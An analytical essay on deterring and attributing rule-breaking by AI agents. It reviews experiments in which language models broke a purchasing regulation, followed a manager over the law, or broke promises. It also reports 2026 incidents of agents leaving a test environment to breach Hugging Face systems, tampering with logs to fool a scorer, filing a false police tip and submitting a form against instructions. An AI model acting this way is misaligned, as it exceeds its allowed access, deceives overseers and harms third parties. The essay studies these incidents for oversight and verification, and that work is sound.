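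In a well-known field study, adding a penalty seemed to make a violation more attractive. These models can't produce that result because they treat a penalty only as a loss to the violator.

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten day-care centres in Haifa for twenty weeks in 1998. Parents sometimes arrived after closing time, so a teacher had to stay with their children. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. Late pick-ups at those centres rose from an average of 8 a week to about 16. The centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, but late pick-ups did not fall, and they averaged about 19 a week over the last four weeks. At the four centres without a fine, the average stayed between 8 and 10.

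*Is a Fine Still a Price?*, a replication project, describes the better-known explanation, which is that the fine turned extra care into something parents could buy, and paying for it replaced their sense of obligation.

Gneezy and Rustichini give more weight to an explanation based on what parents learned from the fine. Before the fine, the contract did not specify what would happen to parents who were often late, and they might have feared something serious, such as the centre expelling their child. Parents could infer from the fine that the worst penalty was 10 shekels, when a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. They tested this over a few weeks, found it was true, and came late more often. Removing the fine did not bring back their earlier uncertainty.

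Detection played no part in this, because parents knew the teacher would see them arrive late. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that a very large fine would have worked. If their explanation is right, a penalty can reduce compliance when it is smaller than people had feared. An AI agent may react the same way when its prompt mentions a weak penalty.

### What agents did when told about a fine

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested this on twelve language models. Each model played a company's purchasing assistant, and an employee asked it which of five vendors to buy printer toner from. The prompt mentioned a state regulation on purchases over $1,000 from vendors without ISO 14001, an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner.

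Breaking the rule saved the company $2,400, which it kept even if it was fined. This matches the version of Becker's condition in which the offender keeps the gain, so compliance pays only if the audit probability is at least the gain divided by the fine (g/F). The audit risk was described to the models only in words.

| Fine | Stated audit risk | Audit probability at which compliance breaks even |
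|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | "unlikely but possible" | 1 |
| $4,800 | "possible" | 1/2 |
| $7,200 | "likely" | 1/3 |

With the smallest fine, even a certain audit would only cancel out the saving. An assistant that cared only about cost should therefore break the rule, whatever it takes "unlikely" to mean. With the largest fine it should comply if "likely" means more than one chance in three. Only the middle case depends heavily on interpretation. (Faster delivery adds to the value of breaking the rule, so the true break-even points are somewhat higher.)

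Okamoto and colleagues also varied the wording of the rule. In one version they wrote that the regulation "requires" certified vendors, in another they said only that a regulation existed, and in a third they added that it wasn't mandatory. They ran each combination about 25 times per model. The average share of compliant choices across the twelve models was as follows.

| Wording | No fine mentioned | $2,400 | $4,800 | $7,200 |
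|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 98% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| Neutral | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
| Optional | 15% | 34% | 56% | 73% |

Among the three fines, compliance rises with the size and likelihood of the penalty, as deterrence theory predicts. But in the first two rows, mentioning a weak penalty lowers compliance compared with mentioning none.

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. When the rule was a requirement, Gemini 3 Flash complied 100% of the time with no fine mentioned, 34% with the small fine, 86% with the medium one and 100% with the large one. Gemma 4's compliance fell from 100% to 48% with the small fine and also recovered as the fine grew. Five other models stayed at 100% in the first three of these conditions. Okamoto and colleagues write in their introduction that penalty information substantially reduced compliance in every model, but their results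 contradict this.

They interpret the fall as the day-care effect, in which a fine turns a prohibition into a price. However, every prompt that mentioned the small fine also said that an audit was unlikely. A model that had assumed strict enforcement would have learned that enforcement was weaker, which is closer to Gneezy and Rustichini's information-based explanation. This could also account for the bottom row. If the prompt says that a rule is optional, a model has no reason to expect a penalty, so even a weak one is worse than it expected. A test to separate the two explanations would have to mention the fine but not the odds of an audit.

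If models treat a fine as a price, calling it a "charge" should make them more willing to pay it. With the medium penalty, Gemini 3 Flash complied 64% of the time when the prompt called the penalty a "fine" and 28% when it used "charge". But compliance was 60% with "surcharge", which sounds just as commercial. With 25 trials for each word, the results don't show a clear pattern.

It is also unclear whether the models were calculating at all. In one version, the assistant was under a company policy to minimise costs and not to let fines override savings where the expected fine was lower than the extra cost of complying. When an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, the expected fine exceeded that cost, so the policy gave no reason to break the rule. Even so, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 complied at most 4% of the time. They apparently responded to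 the general demand for savings and ignored the condition about expected fines.

### News that somebody else paid

Okamoto and colleagues found that, with the small fine and neutral wording, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time. When the employee also told the model that the Austin office had just paid a fine for using an uncertified vendor, compliance rose to 92%. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance rose from 12% to 80%.

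A higher estimate of the audit risk can't explain this by itself, because the fine in the prompt, $2,400, is too small to make compliance worthwhile financially even if an audit were certain. But according to the message, Austin had paid "the full $4,800 fine", and the models may have relied on that larger figure. When the prompt gave a fine of $4,800 and described an audit as "possible", Grok complied 83% of the time without any news from Austin. Much of the effect could therefore come from the larger fine. The message also said that the legal department wanted people to keep the case in mind, which could have led the models to treat the rule as more important.

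One model seems to have followed the other office's example instead. GLM 4.7 Flash complied 16% of the time when the fine was small, and 24% after hearing that Austin had paid. After hearing that Austin had used a certified vendor and passed its audit, it complied 62% of the time. News that Austin had broken the rule without consequences had less effect overall and significantly lowered compliance in only two of the twelve models.

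In 96% of the 6,743 cases where a model broke the rule, its reply to the employee mentioned the regulation, the audit or the fine. In the other 4%, the reply recommended an uncertified vendor purely on price, quality or delivery. The share of these silent violations ranged from 1.6% for Llama 4 Maverick to 7.4% for Mistral Small, and it did not rise or fall with how often a model broke the rule.

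These replies went to an employee of the company that would benefit, so they show openness towards the principal but not towards an inspector. They would still be valuable to an inspector who could read them, because a recommendation containing the words "even with the fine we come out ahead" makes it hard for the company to claim afterwards that the breach was an accident.

### A manager who sees every contribution

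The fines in the purchasing test existed only in the prompt, but in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), agents could actually lose tokens. Five agents play twenty rounds of the paper's Hierarchical Game. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so an agent gets back only 0.32 of each token it contributes. Compared with contributing all 20 tokens, keeping them gains an agent 13.6 and leaves each of the others 6.4 worse off.

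In some versions, one agent is a manager that sees how much each worker contributed, while the workers see only the total. The manager can spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishment, and each token takes 3 from the target. Spending 5 tokens on a worker is enough to make keeping everything unprofitable, so the manager can deter two such workers at once, but not three. If the punishment persuades a worker to contribute fully for even one more round, the manager gets back 6.4 tokens for the 5 it spent.

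Agents based on Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of cases without a manager or any communication, and in 100% of cases with a manager. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that enforcement makes such agents cooperate.

Other results from Seyedin and colleagues suggest that communication caused most of the increase. The agents could talk to each other in every version with a manager, but not in the version that produced the 16% figure. When the researchers varied communication without a manager, Grok went from 4.5% in silence to 95% with public messages, so the manager can have added at most five points. Qwen Plus went from 0% to 62% through communication alone and reached between 56% and 76% with a manager, depending on the method of choosing one. Grok's two scores in silence, 16% and 4.5%, come from the same conditions, which shows how much the results can vary by chance.

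Groups of mixed models provide better evidence that oversight matters, because they could talk both with and without a manager. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the five groups that included Qwen, and by half a point in the one that did not. In the groups that included both Grok and Qwen, both models' contributions fell towards zero by the last round. However, each group played only twice without a manager. The manager could also hand out rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of threatening punishment.

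Seyedin and colleagues then varied how much information the agents got about punishments. In the transparent version, every agent saw whom the manager had punished and why. In the hidden version, only the target got this information. In the anonymous version, the target saw that it had lost tokens but got no explanation. The researchers counted a promise as deceptive if the contribution differed from it by more than 5 tokens or 25%.

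Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3 broke no promises in the transparent version, but broke 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% respectively in the anonymous one. Qwen broke about 21% of its promises in both. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that accountability keeps most models honest, and compare the effect to people behaving better when they feel watched.

But the manager saw every contribution in all three versions, so hiding the punishment did not change the detection probability q. The versions differed in whether an agent could connect a loss to its own broken promise, and whether the others could learn from it. That could well matter, because agents can't learn to avoid a penalty they don't understand. The effects are small, though. With five agents, twenty rounds and at most five repetitions, 2% is ten messages or fewer. The paper also lists four models in its appendix but reports results for six.

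### Fear of a penalty, respect for the rule, or the example of others

Okamoto and colleagues compare three explanations of why people obey rules. The first is deterrence, as in Becker's account. The second is legitimacy, where people comply because they accept the authority behind the rule. The third is social norms, where people comply because others do or because others would disapprove of a breach.

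Deterrence explains why larger, more likely fines worked better than small, unlikely ones, but not why compliance was high under the small fine. When the rule was a requirement, nine of the twelve models followed it at least 84% of the time, although an audit was unlikely and the fine was no larger than the saving from breaking the rule.

Legitimacy explains the behaviour of those nine models better, and it also explains why wording mattered. With the small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 92% of the time when told that the state "expects" certified vendors and 24% when told that it "recommends" them. But respect for authority can also lead a model to break a rule. When a manager at the company the assistant worked for authorised it to use any vendor, Grok, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 followed the manager over the law every time, even with the largest fine.

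Social pressure also raised compliance. When the prompt mentioned that local community groups were criticising companies over uncertified suppliers, compliance without a fine averaged 94%, compared with about 70% for the neutral regulation alone. Losing reputation may also cost a company money, so deterrence could explain part of the increase.

A deadline had the most consistent effect. When the employee said that the toner was urgent and the certified vendors were too slow, every model complied 9% of the time or less under the small fine and neutral wording. A deadline raises the gain from a breach, so deterrence could explain the result, but the models may equally have put the employee's immediate problem ahead of the rule. A standing instruction to obey the law whatever the user asks brought only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, back to 100% compliance.

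None of the three explanations covers all the models, so an inspector can't use one method for every agent. Announcing the odds and the fine might restrain one model and make another less careful. In this test, when penalties were small, it was safer to state the rule as a strict requirement and leave out the figures. Leaving them out would conflict with the inspection game, where the operator has to announce its inspection rate to get full compliance. The operator could resolve this by giving the rate to the firm, which makes the commercial decision, and giving the firm's agent only the rule.

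### From a regulator to a rival

These experiments do not test the main predictions of the inspection game. The purchasing assistants answered separate requests and never paid a fine, so they could not learn how often audits really took place. The Hierarchical Game did impose penalties, but its manager saw everything for free. Neither test had an inspector that could save money by inspecting less. We therefore don't know whether an AI inspector would inspect less often when penalties rise, or whether other agents would notice.

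The purchasing rule also came from a state, and no competitor suffered when the assistant broke it. It is hard to say which way these differences bias the results. A model may take a law more seriously than a private agreement between two firms. On the other hand, a model trained to be honest might resist inventing a quote more strongly than recommending an uncertified vendor, which involves no lie. A rival probably also has less access than a regulator, which lowers d, and less power to impose a large penalty.

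The purchasing assistants knew about enforcement only from their prompts, which in practice the manufacturer would write. Even if a marketplace inspected 41% of negotiations, the manufacturer could tell its agent that inspections almost never happen, or not mention them at all. The announced inspection rate can deter the agent only if the manufacturer passes it on, and the manufacturer has little reason to do so unless the penalty is large enough to make it want an honest agent.

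## Breaches without a known culprit and breaches found late

The marketplace operator in the inspection game always knew whom to fine, because only the manufacturer could have lied, but victims of a breach often don't know who committed it. Suppose somebody is sending the supplier forged emails in the manufacturer's name. Analysis of the emails' wording and routing narrows the suspects to two competitors, A and B, and identifies the right one 70% of the time.

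If A and B forge emails equally often, a finding against either is right 70% of the time. If A forges twice as often as B, then out of 300 forgeries, A sent 200 and B sent 100. The analysis attributes 70 of B's forgeries and 60 of A's to B, so a finding against B is right in 70 cases out of 130, or 54%. A finding against A is right 82% of the time.

### How one aggressive suspect shelters the others

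In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) model this problem with cyberwarfare in mind. One of several potential attackers gets a chance to strike a defender. An attacker gains by striking, and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender sees a noisy signal of whether an attack took place and who was behind it, then decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone. The defender gains y by retaliating against the guilty attacker and loses 1 − y by retaliating against an innocent one, so it retaliates only if the suspect is guilty with probability at least 1 − y.

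Suppose y is 0.4 for the manufacturer, so it must be 60% sure of a finding to act on it. If both competitors forge equally often, it acts on a finding against either. If A forges twice as often as B, a finding against B is only 54% reliable and the manufacturer ignores it. B can then forge emails without being punished, so it forges more, which makes findings against it more reliable. If A's rate stays the same, those findings become 60% reliable once B forges about 64% as often as A, up from 50%.

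Baliga and colleagues proved that, in general, if any attacker becomes more aggressive, every other attacker strikes at least as often as before, even though the attackers never communicate and gain nothing directly from each other's attacks. This escalation is limited because suspicion depends on how often each suspect attacks relative to the others. The model therefore has a single equilibrium, whereas many models of crime waves can settle at either a high or a low level of crime.

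A victim therefore can't deter its rivals one at a time. If the manufacturer watches only its worst competitor, the others can break the rules and let that competitor take the blame. Baliga and colleagues make the same objection to the American defence strategy of 2018, which concentrated on China and Russia.

An attacker can also disguise its attack as someone else's. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, the best rival to imitate is one that attacks often. It also helps if the rival's attacks are easy to detect and identify, because a signal that points to such a rival is especially convincing.

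### Better detection can weaken deterrence

The model separates three errors. The defender may see an attack that never happened, miss one that did, or blame the wrong attacker. Four kinds of improvement always strengthen deterrence, or at least never weaken it:

- reducing false alarms;
- detecting more attacks, if the defender always identifies the culprits of the newly detected ones correctly;
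- detecting more attacks of every kind, if this doesn't affect how well the defender identifies the culprit;
- no longer detecting attacks that the defender can't attribute to the real culprit with enough confidence to retaliate.

The last item is surprising because it means the defender is better off knowing less. Detecting an attack that it can't attribute to the culprit doesn't lead it to retaliate against the culprit, but does make the same signal less reliable as evidence against everyone else.

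Detecting more attacks can backfire if their origin is hard to identify. Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers for Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as the attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Iran misses a third of the Israeli attacks, and the rest look Israeli. A third of the Saudi attacks go unnoticed, a third look Israeli and a third are unmistakably Saudi. An attack that looks Israeli is Israeli 76% of the time, so Iran retaliates against Israel.

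Iran then starts to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. A signal pointing to Saudi Arabia used to be right every time and is now right only 38% of the time. Iran stops acting on it, so Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. The extra Saudi attacks make the other signal right only 62% of the time, and Iran stops acting on that too. Israel and Saudi Arabia now both attack whenever they can, although Iran misses fewer attacks than before.

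Improving good evidence can also do harm. In another example, traffic from North Korean servers accompanies 75% of North Korean attacks but also appears in 25% of periods without an attack. American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses. It appears in a quarter of the attacks and leaves no doubt that North Korea is responsible for them. But when the traffic appears without the code, the United States now has more reason to suspect a false alarm, so it retaliates in only a third of those cases. Before the discovery, it retaliated in two thirds of the cases where it saw the traffic. The chance of an attack rises from a quarter to a third.

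A defender can do better by committing to a response in advance, as the marketplace operator did with its inspection rate. In the model, such a commitment makes every attacker strike less often. The best policy may still be to respond less to a vague signal, which is more likely to be a false alarm once attacks are rarer. Baliga and colleagues also recommend directing extra retaliation at the attackers who are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive.

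Adding a milder penalty can also weaken deterrence. If the manufacturer can cut off trade or file a complaint, it may choose the complaint whenever it is unsure, and its competitors will expect this.

### Why AI agents are hard to attribute

Wording is useful evidence only if the suspects write differently. If competitors A and B use the same language model, the style of a forged email may reveal which model wrote it but not which firm used it. Without other evidence, the manufacturer's estimate drops from 70% to 50%.

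If the firms use different models, each model's record affects how suspicious its user looks. Suppose firm A's model forges emails five times as often as firm B's when both have the same opportunities. If the analysis still names the right suspect 70% of the time, a finding against A would be right 92% of the time, but a finding against B only 32%. B could then escape blame for a forgery because A's model has the worse record, even if A had never asked for one.

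It is also unclear what counts as one agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "agent instance" for a model running for a particular user, with its own history, memory and tools. A firm can start a thousand instances in the morning and delete them in the evening, and it loses nothing if an instance it was about to delete is penalised. An instance can also divide a harmful task among sub-agents so that nothing any of them does looks like a breach on its own.

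The usual technical traces don't reliably identify the agent behind a breach. As Chan and colleagues point out, an IP address can change, and several users can share it. An access token shows a service which account an agent used, but it can't link that agent to its activity elsewhere or to the sub-agents it created.

Even a victim that sees everything that happens on its own systems may depend on the agent's operator to identify the culprit. On 20 October 2026, about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for administrator credentials and confidential evaluation records. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language account, reports that Epoch noticed the activity but couldn't independently confirm which model was responsible. Trajectory Labs, the company running the experiment, said it had used Google's Gemini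 4 Argon.

Identifying the operator and the model did not settle who was to blame. Trajectory Labs had given the agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up, but said it had not told them to break into anything. The instructions and the model both contributed to the breach, and they came from different companies.

### Tying an agent to a principal

Chan and colleagues describe three tools that could help. The first, identity binding, links the verified identity of a person or company to an agent or its actions, as a licence plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it only when somebody has a legitimate claim.

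The second is certification, in which an auditor or another party vouches for some property of the agent, such as which tools it can use or how closely a person supervises it. The third is an agent ID, a unique identifier for an instance of an agent. It can carry the agent's certificates, point to its principal, and link sub-agents to the agent that created them.

In the example, the marketplace could require each firm's agent to sign its messages with a key registered to the firm. The supplier could then check who sent a signed message instead of guessing from the wording. It could also ignore any unsigned email that claimed to come from the manufacturer, so the forgeries would stop working.

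These tools only cover agents that use them. A competitor could still send forged emails to a supplier that accepts unsigned ones. Identity metadata attached to a message can get lost or removed, and collecting it creates privacy risks. Logs of an identified agent's actions could also show attackers which agents are worth hijacking. A firm might drop an ID with a bad record and register a new one.

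Attackers can also steal an agent's registered key, and a stolen key may be worse than no key. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, attackers prefer to imitate rivals whose attacks are easy to identify. A registered key makes its owner very easy to identify, so a thief can frame the owner more convincingly by using the key than by imitating the owner's writing style. Identity binding therefore needs a quick way to report and cancel stolen keys.

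Certificates have their own weaknesses. A claim about how an agent will behave can become outdated as the agent runs, and the other side has to know that the certificate belongs to the instance it is dealing with. The certifier may also be careless. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often failed to check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

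None of these tools shows whether the principal wanted the breach. An outsider may have hijacked a correctly identified agent, for example by planting instructions on a web page it would read. The firms could avoid arguing about this by agreeing that each pays for any breach by its agents, whatever the reason. That would sometimes penalise a firm for an accident or somebody else's crime, but it would give each firm a reason to protect and supervise its agents.

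### When the discovery comes too late

Now suppose the victim always identifies the liar, but only D months after the lie, and then retaliates permanently. In the earlier table, an honest firm earned 3 a month, a firm that lied to an honest partner earned 5, and two lying firms earned 1 each.

A firm that has lied once has no reason to return to honesty, because the retaliation is coming anyway. It will therefore lie in every month until the first discovery. It gains 2 a month for D months and loses 2 a month from then on. In present value, the gain is 2(1 − δ^D)/(1 − δ) and the loss is 2δ^D/(1 − δ), so honesty is at least as good when

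δ^D ≥ 1/2.

For D = 1, this is the earlier condition for permanent retaliation. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threat works if discovery takes 13 months (0.95^13 is 0.51) but fails at 14. With a discount factor of 0.9 the limit is 6 months, and with 0.99 it is 68. These limits assume that every lie is eventually discovered, and they are shorter if some never are.

Most of the harm comes from the further lies the firm tells before its first is discovered. If the firm could lie only once, the same threat would deter it even with a delay of 58 months at a discount factor of 0.95.

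The condition means that at least half the value of the relationship must still lie ahead when the breach is discovered. This depends on how soon the dealings end, and many agents will deal with each other only once. Negotiating every hour instead of every month makes no difference in itself, because an agent discounts the next hour much less than the next month. If two agents deal daily and there is a 1% chance each day that their firms stop trading, δ is at most 0.99 and the limit is 68 days.

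A fine doesn't depend on future trade. If the marketplace fines the firm on discovery, the fine has to cover all the gains since the first lie, plus interest at the firm's own discount rate:

F ≥ 2(δ^−D − 1)/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.95, this comes to about 2 after one month, 38 after 13 months and 97 after two years. The firm may no longer be able to pay by then, so the marketplace would do better to take a deposit at the start and hold it for longer than breaches usually take to discover. Someone also has to keep records that the firm cannot alter.

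### When slower reporting helps

Delay can also be useful if the evidence is unreliable. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) compares three changes: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between moves, and quicker reporting of the evidence. If the players can observe each other's actions perfectly, all three have the same effect. With imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always makes more cooperation possible, but shorter periods and quicker reporting make less cooperation possible once the interest rate is low.

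The alarm from the section on reciprocity (q = 0.2, f = 0.05) shows why. When the firms retaliated after each alarm, false alarms cost each honest firm at least 0.67 a month, leaving it with at most 2.33.

Suppose the marketplace instead keeps the results sealed and opens them every two months, and the firms retaliate only if the alarm went off in both months. If both firms are honest, this happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. A single lie raises the probability to 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. To cancel the gain of 2 from a lie, the retaliation must cost each firm 2/0.0075, or about 267. Honest firms suffer it with probability 0.0025, which again costs them 0.67 on average, but every two months instead of every month. Their average monthly payoff rises to 2.67.

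The results have to stay sealed for this to work. If the firms learned that the alarm had been silent in the first month, either could lie in the second without risk.

The retaliation also has to cost a firm about 89 months of honest profit. Even permanent retaliation costs that much only if the firm's discount factor δ is at least about 0.994, so firms with a δ of 0.95 can't use this scheme. It suits patient rivals and small, frequent breaches, but not a breach like an attack on a hospital, where it would make no sense to wait two months before opening the evidence.

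### How long discoveries took in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of how late breaches are found in practice. The agents broke limits that their developers or testers had set, mostly during evaluations. None of the incidents involved a pact between rivals.

In the best-known case, OpenAI agents meant to be confined to a test environment broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, OpenAI didn't detect the activity until 19 July. OpenAI says it discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

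Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists other incidents. An OpenAI research agent accessed an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June. Claude models accessed the systems of three organisations between April and July, and a Gemini model breached the systems of three companies in May. In July, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false anonymous tip about a murder. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October, along with a federal form that an agent had submitted against instructions.

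| Breach | When it happened | When it came out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's production systems | 11–13 July | OpenAI traced it on 20 July | 7 to 9 days |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | The Australian government learned of it on 10 September | 84 days |
| Systems of three organisations (Claude) | April to July | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Up to about four months |
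| False tip to the Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October | 10 to 14 weeks |

The last column doesn't always measure the same thing, because a developer may have known about a breach for some time before disclosing it. The disclosure date is what matters for retaliation, since the victim can't respond to a breach it doesn't know about. A delay of 84 days would be short enough for two firms that deal monthly and have a discount factor of 0.95, but too long for the agents that deal daily and have a 1% chance of parting each day. The chance that those agents are still dealing with each other after 84 days is only 0.99^84, or 0.43.

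Delays between rivals would probably be longer. In these cases the developers had the logs and eventually said what had happened, although it embarrassed them. A firm whose agent had gained an advantage by breaking a pact would have less reason to search its logs and more reason to keep quiet. The table also leaves out every breach that nobody has found, and those may be the best hidden. Cross mentions a survey by Salt Security, a security company, in which nearly half of the professionals questioned had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an AI agent in the past year. The figure combines confirmed and suspected actions, so it can't show how many the firms traced.

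The Hugging Face case also shows that it is much easier to identify the principal than the individual agents. METR, an evaluation group, and Redwood Research, a research organisation, found that 1,206 agents had exchanged messages on a board they weren't supposed to have, and estimated that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI ran all of them, so the exact number hardly matters for assigning responsibility. The investigators also found attempts to tamper with logs, apparently aimed at an automated scorer rather than at people. If those logs had been the only evidence, even OpenAI might have had trouble working out what its agents did.

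### A warning channel between governments

A principal that discovers its own agent's breach could end both the delay and the uncertainty about the culprit by telling the victim. The United States and China have agreed to try something like this. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements after their September summit, which announce a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would take up their new dialogue in Shenzhen and set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

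EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements about the planned US-China AI incident channel did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

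A warning would be most useful for telling accidents from policy, which enemies in the wars Morrow studied found hard to do. A state that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident, but it would usually keep quiet at first and hope to escape blame. A warning is therefore fairly convincing if it is sent before the victim has noticed anything, but it proves very little once the victim has traced the attack.

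A government can give early warning of an incident only after the company running the agent reports it. Triolo says both countries would need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. In October, three US federal agencies published guidance on preparing for and reporting incidents with rogue agents, but the guidance is voluntary (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

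## Proving afterwards that the rules were kept

An early warning helps only if the principal wants to send one. Otherwise the injured side has to work out what happened from records that the suspected side keeps, and a firm or state that broke a rule has good reason to alter them. Inspectors enforcing a treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same problem.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Many armed drones can already fly themselves while a remote operator chooses the targets. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, pointed out that making such a drone fully autonomous could be as simple as changing a software setting. An inspector would see no difference. Armed forces would probably refuse to let anyone read the control software, and Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that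 they could upload another version soon after the inspector left.

Gubrud and Altmann proposed a treaty that would require an accountable human to order every attack. An international organisation would examine attacks afterwards for evidence of that order.

### Sealing the record of an attack

During each attack, the control station records the video and other data on the operator's screen, a second video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. It also records codes for the operator and the responsible commander, which could be stored on physical keys that the weapon needs to work. The record runs from just before the operator selects the target until shortly after the order to fire. The weapon separately records when it fired. The state keeps both records.

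A hash function keeps the state from editing them later. It turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to make a second file with the same hash.

A device at the control station stores the hash with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box", because everyone may know how its hardware and software work. The treaty organisation collects the hashes during regular visits or over a secure channel. Someone who stole the organisation's whole database would learn nothing useful about the attacks.

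Cryptographers call this a commitment. The state keeps the record and gives the neutral organisation only its hash. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the organisation picks an attack, asks for the record and computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, the state has not changed the record since it handed over the original hash.

The weapon has a glass box too, which detects the launch of a missile or the firing of a gun. Right after the attack, the control station sends its hash to the weapon, so that the weapon's box holds proof of their contact. The order must also be timestamped before the shot, since a later order can't have caused it. A weapon that destroys itself in the attack has to send its data to the control station beforehand.

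The manufacturer could use the same method for its rival quotes. Each time its agent mentions a cheaper supplier, the firm seals the quote and sends the hash to the marketplace. The supplier doesn't learn who the competitor is, but the manufacturer can't invent a quote a year later to cover a lie. Short records need more protection than the long videos used for weapons, because their contents are easier to guess and check against the hash. If the record contained only a price between $0.01 and $10.00, anyone with the hash could try all 1,000 possible prices to find the match. The firm avoids this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it.

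### Where the records can fail

A matching hash proves that nobody has changed a record since the state sealed it. The record may still be false or incomplete, and the state may refuse to produce it.

The simplest way to cheat is to log nothing. If a state fired a weapon that had no glass box, inspectors would have no hash to check. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register all remotely operated weapons and would have inspectors test the boxes, but this covers only the weapons that a state declares. Nuclear inspections had a similar gap. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an inspection system that concentrated on declared nuclear sites repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite it. States then strengthened the system, and the strongest versions have had no known major failure,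 though they faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating.

To find unlogged attacks, inspectors need evidence that the suspect doesn't control. Altmann suggests looking for reactions too fast for a human, or for a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could steer. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, adds intercepted communications and the wreckage of downed drones. A drone that could not receive remote commands almost certainly chose its own targets, while one without a specialised AI chip probably did not. But pre-programmed routes can make a large group of drones look autonomous, and military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. A state could also slow its weapons to human speed, although it would then lose much of the advantage of autonomy.

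Unlogged messages between two firms are easier to catch, because the supplier has a copy. If the marketplace holds no hash for a quote the manufacturer's agent sent, the firms can treat that as a breach. When an agent attacks a third party, its rival gets no such copy and has to rely on the victim's logs.

False input is harder to rule out. A state could stage the video of the operator's hands, and the hash would seal the fake as securely as a genuine recording. Gubrud and Altmann try to make forgery difficult by requiring the video, the commands, the keys and the two clocks to agree. The state must also seal the forged version before it knows which attacks the inquiry will examine or what other evidence will emerge. Altmann concedes that researchers still need to study cheating and countermeasures systematically.

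An AI agent may falsify the record of its own actions, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in the Hugging Face attack. The software that records and hashes those actions therefore has to run where the agent can't reach it. Even an accurate log of the manufacturer's messages can't show that a competing supplier really made an offer, so the marketplace also needs that supplier's signature on the quote.

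A party may also refuse to open its records. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that inspectors can presume a violation when somebody refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty can make the refusal itself a violation. The penalty for refusing has to be about as large as the penalty for the breach. Suppose a manufacturer loses 8 for a proven lie and 2 for a refusal. If its records contain a lie, it will always refuse, so it risks losing only 2. Even if a refusal also cancels the gain of 2 from the lie, the marketplace has to demand half of all records to deter lying, compared with a fifth if the penalty for refusing were also 8.

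A heavy penalty for refusal is hard on an honest party with a real secret in the record. Gubrud and Altmann would let a state reveal only selected details to the inquiry. (The state has to hash the parts of the record separately for this to work, since a single hash can be checked only against the whole file.)

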